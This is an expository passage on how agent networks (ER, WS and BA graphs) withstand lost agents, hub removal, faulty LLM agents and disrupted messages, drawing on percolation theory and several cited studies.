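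A fair test of ER, WS and BA graphs would need perhaps 100 agents for the families to differ clearly. Hubs are a problem because an agent with 20 neighbours normally has to read 20 messages. Directed links would solve this. Every agent could read messages from four others, while the number of readers per agent followed an ER, WS or BA pattern. A hub would then have a large audience without a longer prompt, and all three groups would use about the same number of tokens.

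## Losing agents and working with faulty ones

Apart from the committed minorities in the naming game, the agents described so far all worked as intended, and none were lost. Real groups lose members and messages, and some agents make mistakes that others believe. A large BA graph stays connected through more random losses than an ER graph of equal density, but it breaks apart sooner if it loses its hubs. The hubs that protect it from random losses also help errors spread.

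### When a graph falls apart

Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated ER and BA graphs with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). Removing 5% of the nodes at random increased the average path length of the ER graph but did not change that of the BA graph. Random losses do little harm to a BA graph because they mostly hit agents with few links. Removing the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the BA graph's average path length.

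Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the share of agents that a large, randomly wired graph can lose at random before its giant component disappears:

f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1), where κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ the average squared degree. The ratio κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average degree of an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link. It is higher than ⟨k⟩ because well-connected agents are at the end of more links. An agent reached along one link has, on average, κ − 1 other links leading onward. If a fraction f of all agents is lost, an average of (1 − f)(κ − 1) of these onward links remain, and the giant component survives as long as that number is above 1.

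In an ER graph with an average degree of 4, ⟨k²⟩ is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ is 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The survivors of random losses also form an ER graph, with an average degree of 4(1 − f), which falls to 1 at the same threshold. The network starts to break up well before then. After half the agents have gone, the largest connected group contains about 80% of the survivors, and after 70% have gone, it contains only 31%.

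In a BA graph, κ rises as the graph grows because the hubs get larger, so the threshold slowly approaches 100%. With 10,000 agents and m = 2, κ is about 11, which gives a threshold of roughly 90%.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for removing the best-connected agents first. The table compares these calculations with the simulations by Albert and colleagues.

| Graph | Random losses, calculated | Random losses, simulated | Hubs first, calculated | Hubs first, simulated |
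|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 75% | 28% | 36% | 28% |
| BA | About 90% | Faint sign at 75% | 17% | 18% |

The simulated 28% for random losses in the ER graph can't be right, because the survivors at that point still have nearly three neighbours each on average, and about 93% of them should be in one group. The two graphs rank the same with either figure.

Albert and colleagues put WS graphs in the same class as ER graphs because the nodes within each have nearly equal degrees, but they did not simulate WS graphs. A WS graph with few rewired links is probably more fragile than an ER graph. A ring lattice with four neighbours per agent has a gap wherever two adjacent agents are lost. Among 1,000 agents, losing 10% at random would open about nine such gaps, and only the rewired links would connect the pieces. An ER graph of equal density would keep about 97% of its surviving agents in one connected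 group.

### Why the contrast is smaller in practice

*Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume, 2009) found that finite power-law and ER graphs differ much less in how they withstand random node loss than the theory for infinite graphs suggests. The study used graphs of 100,000 nodes and counted a graph as broken once its largest connected group held less than 5% of the original nodes. For one kind of power-law graph with the same exponent as a BA graph, theory predicts a threshold of 100%, but the graphs broke when 55% of nodes were removed. ER graphs of equal density broke at 34%. A second kind of power-law graph broke at 32%, compared with 26% for ER graphs of equal density.

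Unlike BA graphs with m = 2, these power-law graphs contain many agents with a single link, and losing one neighbour can cut such an agent off. Link, LaViolette and colleagues also studied such graphs in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*. In one that resembled the Internet, losing half the nodes left only about a quarter of the survivors connected in one group, so hubs alone evidently don't make a graph robust.

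The fragility of hubs also looks smaller when one counts the links removed instead of the agents. By the calculation behind the table, removing 17% of the agents in a BA graph, starting with the hubs, removes about 71% of its links. Removing the 36% needed for the ER graph removes about 80%. Magnien and colleagues likewise found power-law graphs no more fragile than ER graphs per link removed. But for someone who has to protect individual agents, the number of agents removed is what matters.

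None of this helps much with a team of ten. The formula describes very large graphs, and under the 5% rule a team of ten would count as broken only when its largest group fell below half an agent. Losing 75% of the team leaves two or three agents, and whether they can still do the job matters more than whether they are linked. Counting cases is easier for small teams. A ring of ten stays connected after any single loss, but a second random loss splits it seven times in nine. In a star of ten, two random losses include the centre one time in five, which isolates all the remaining agents. Otherwise, the rest stay connected.

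### Learners that lose their hubs

A group can lose its connections and still keep most of what it has learned. In *Robustness of Decentralised Learning to Nodes and Data Disruption* (2024), Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues trained 100 agents on a BA graph with m = 2 to recognize handwritten digits. Each agent had a few dozen images and averaged its parameters with its neighbours', as in decentralized gradient descent. Once average accuracy reached a chosen level between 70% and 80%, they removed the ten most central agents, which were also the ten with the most links.

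The graph broke into groups, the largest with only 29 of the 90 survivors, and many agents had no neighbours left. Yet accuracy in the largest group ended only about 1% below that of an undisturbed run. Isolated agents lost 10–20%, but still did much better than agents that had been isolated from the start. They kept some of what they had learned from others, and their own few images helped them keep it.

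In one version, the hubs had no images to train on, so they only averaged their neighbours' parameters and passed on the result. The largest surviving group then did best when the hubs were missing from the start. Early in training, a hub combines many very different networks, and the average is poor unless the hub can retrain it. These hubs could not, so they spread bad parameters even though they kept the graph connected.

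The group learned faster when the hubs had their own images, reaching 80% accuracy after 34 rounds instead of 46. But once the hubs were gone, the remaining agents did slightly better if they had held the data from the start.

Palmieri and colleagues did not test ER or WS graphs, so the experiment cannot show whether a BA graph is a good or bad choice. Losing agents also does less harm in this task than it might in others, because an agent can classify a digit without help. Losing the same ten agents could do far more harm to a team that has to divide up work while acting.

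### One faulty agent in a team of language models

A faulty agent can do more damage than a missing one, because the others may build on its mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent unreliable in each of six existing systems, either through its instructions or by adding errors to its messages. The systems had two to five agents, ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and were given four kinds of task: writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging texts.

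The researchers sorted the systems into three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all agents talk to each other. A hierarchical team also has an agent above the others, such as a judge who hears two debaters. Average scores fell by 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 9.2% and 12.1% for the two kinds of fault, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

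Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchical teams do well because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate this effect from others, because only two systems represent each structure and the systems also differ in roles, prompts and number of agents. One linear and one flat system only wrote code, the task where performance fell most, which may have made those structures look worse.

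Changing how agents handled messages had a large effect without any new structure. In a linear team of three agents, faults reduced the share of correct programs from 76% to 43% or 41%, depending on the type of fault. The share returned to about 75% when every agent was told to challenge what it received and an added inspector checked and corrected all messages.

Occasionally an added error helped. In one case, an obvious mistake prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the first agent then also fixed an older error that nobody had noticed.

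### Lost and damaged messages

Hierarchical teams did very badly in a newer and larger study of a different fault. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between agents, rather than the agents themselves, so that some messages arrived late, incomplete or not at all. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks with three model configurations. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

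Nearly all of this advantage came from the step where an agent handed its evidence to the one that checked or decided. When that message never arrived, the success rate was about 67 percentage points higher in flat teams than in the other two structures. When a request for action or a report of its result went wrong, the three structures differed by less than one point. Flat teams did better at the handoff mainly because the evidence could reach the last agent by another route.

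This may also explain why the two studies rank hierarchies so differently. The judge in a debate receives two answers, so it can compare a bad answer with the other one. If only one route leads to the top, a lost message leaves the top agent with nothing. The number of independent routes to the decision-maker seems to matter more than whether the team has a hierarchy.

Switching to a flat structure, which provided a second route, rescued 19–27% of the runs that had failed, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. When messages arrived with parts missing, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. Attempts to recover the evidence worked only while the fault had not reached every route.

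### More links, more routes for error

None of these studies compares ER, WS and BA graphs of equal density under faults. Albert and colleagues matched ER and BA graphs, but their nodes only had to stay connected. The learning experiment used one BA graph, and the language-model studies used small workflows. The claims that follow about the three families are therefore theoretical.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a graph of a given size can be reliable without faults and still keep errors from spreading. The threshold formula shows why this is difficult. It applies to links as well as agents, so an ER graph with an average degree of 4 keeps its giant component until 75% of its links fail at random. If all links work but an error crosses each one with a fixed probability, the links it can cross are a random sample, like the links that survive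 random failure. The error can therefore reach a large part of the group once that probability exceeds 25%. In the BA graph of 10,000 agents, 10% is enough. Under these assumptions, a graph that tolerates more random losses also lets errors spread when they are less likely to cross each link.

The calculation assumes that a single bad message can mislead an agent, so every extra neighbour adds risk, as extra partners do in TAPE. But if agents follow the majority, extra neighbours help. If each neighbour is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time with three neighbours and less than 0.1% with nine. This only works if the neighbours make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they all run on the same model.

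Barabási's textbook *Network Science* describes a model in which an agent fails once a set share of its neighbours has failed. If that share is 18%, one failed neighbour causes an agent with five neighbours to fail, but not one with six. In random graphs of 10,000 agents, most failures spread through the whole group when agents had three neighbours on average, but stayed small when they had ten. Added links can therefore spread a fault or contain it, depending on how agents weigh what they receive from their neighbours.

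Hubs make this choice more important. The inspector in the coding team was a hub for corrections because every message passed through it. A faulty inspector would have been equally well placed to spread mistakes, much as committed agents at the hubs could overturn a convention. Huang and colleagues also found that scores fell further when the faulty agent gave instructions than when it carried them out, although the difference was only seven or eight programming problems out of 164.

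In a BA graph, a fault at a random agent will usually miss the hubs. But a hub with 40 neighbours is more likely than a less connected agent to receive a mistake from one of its neighbours, and can then pass it on to the other 39. Checking what hubs pass on would protect many agents, as long as the group doesn't depend on a single checker.
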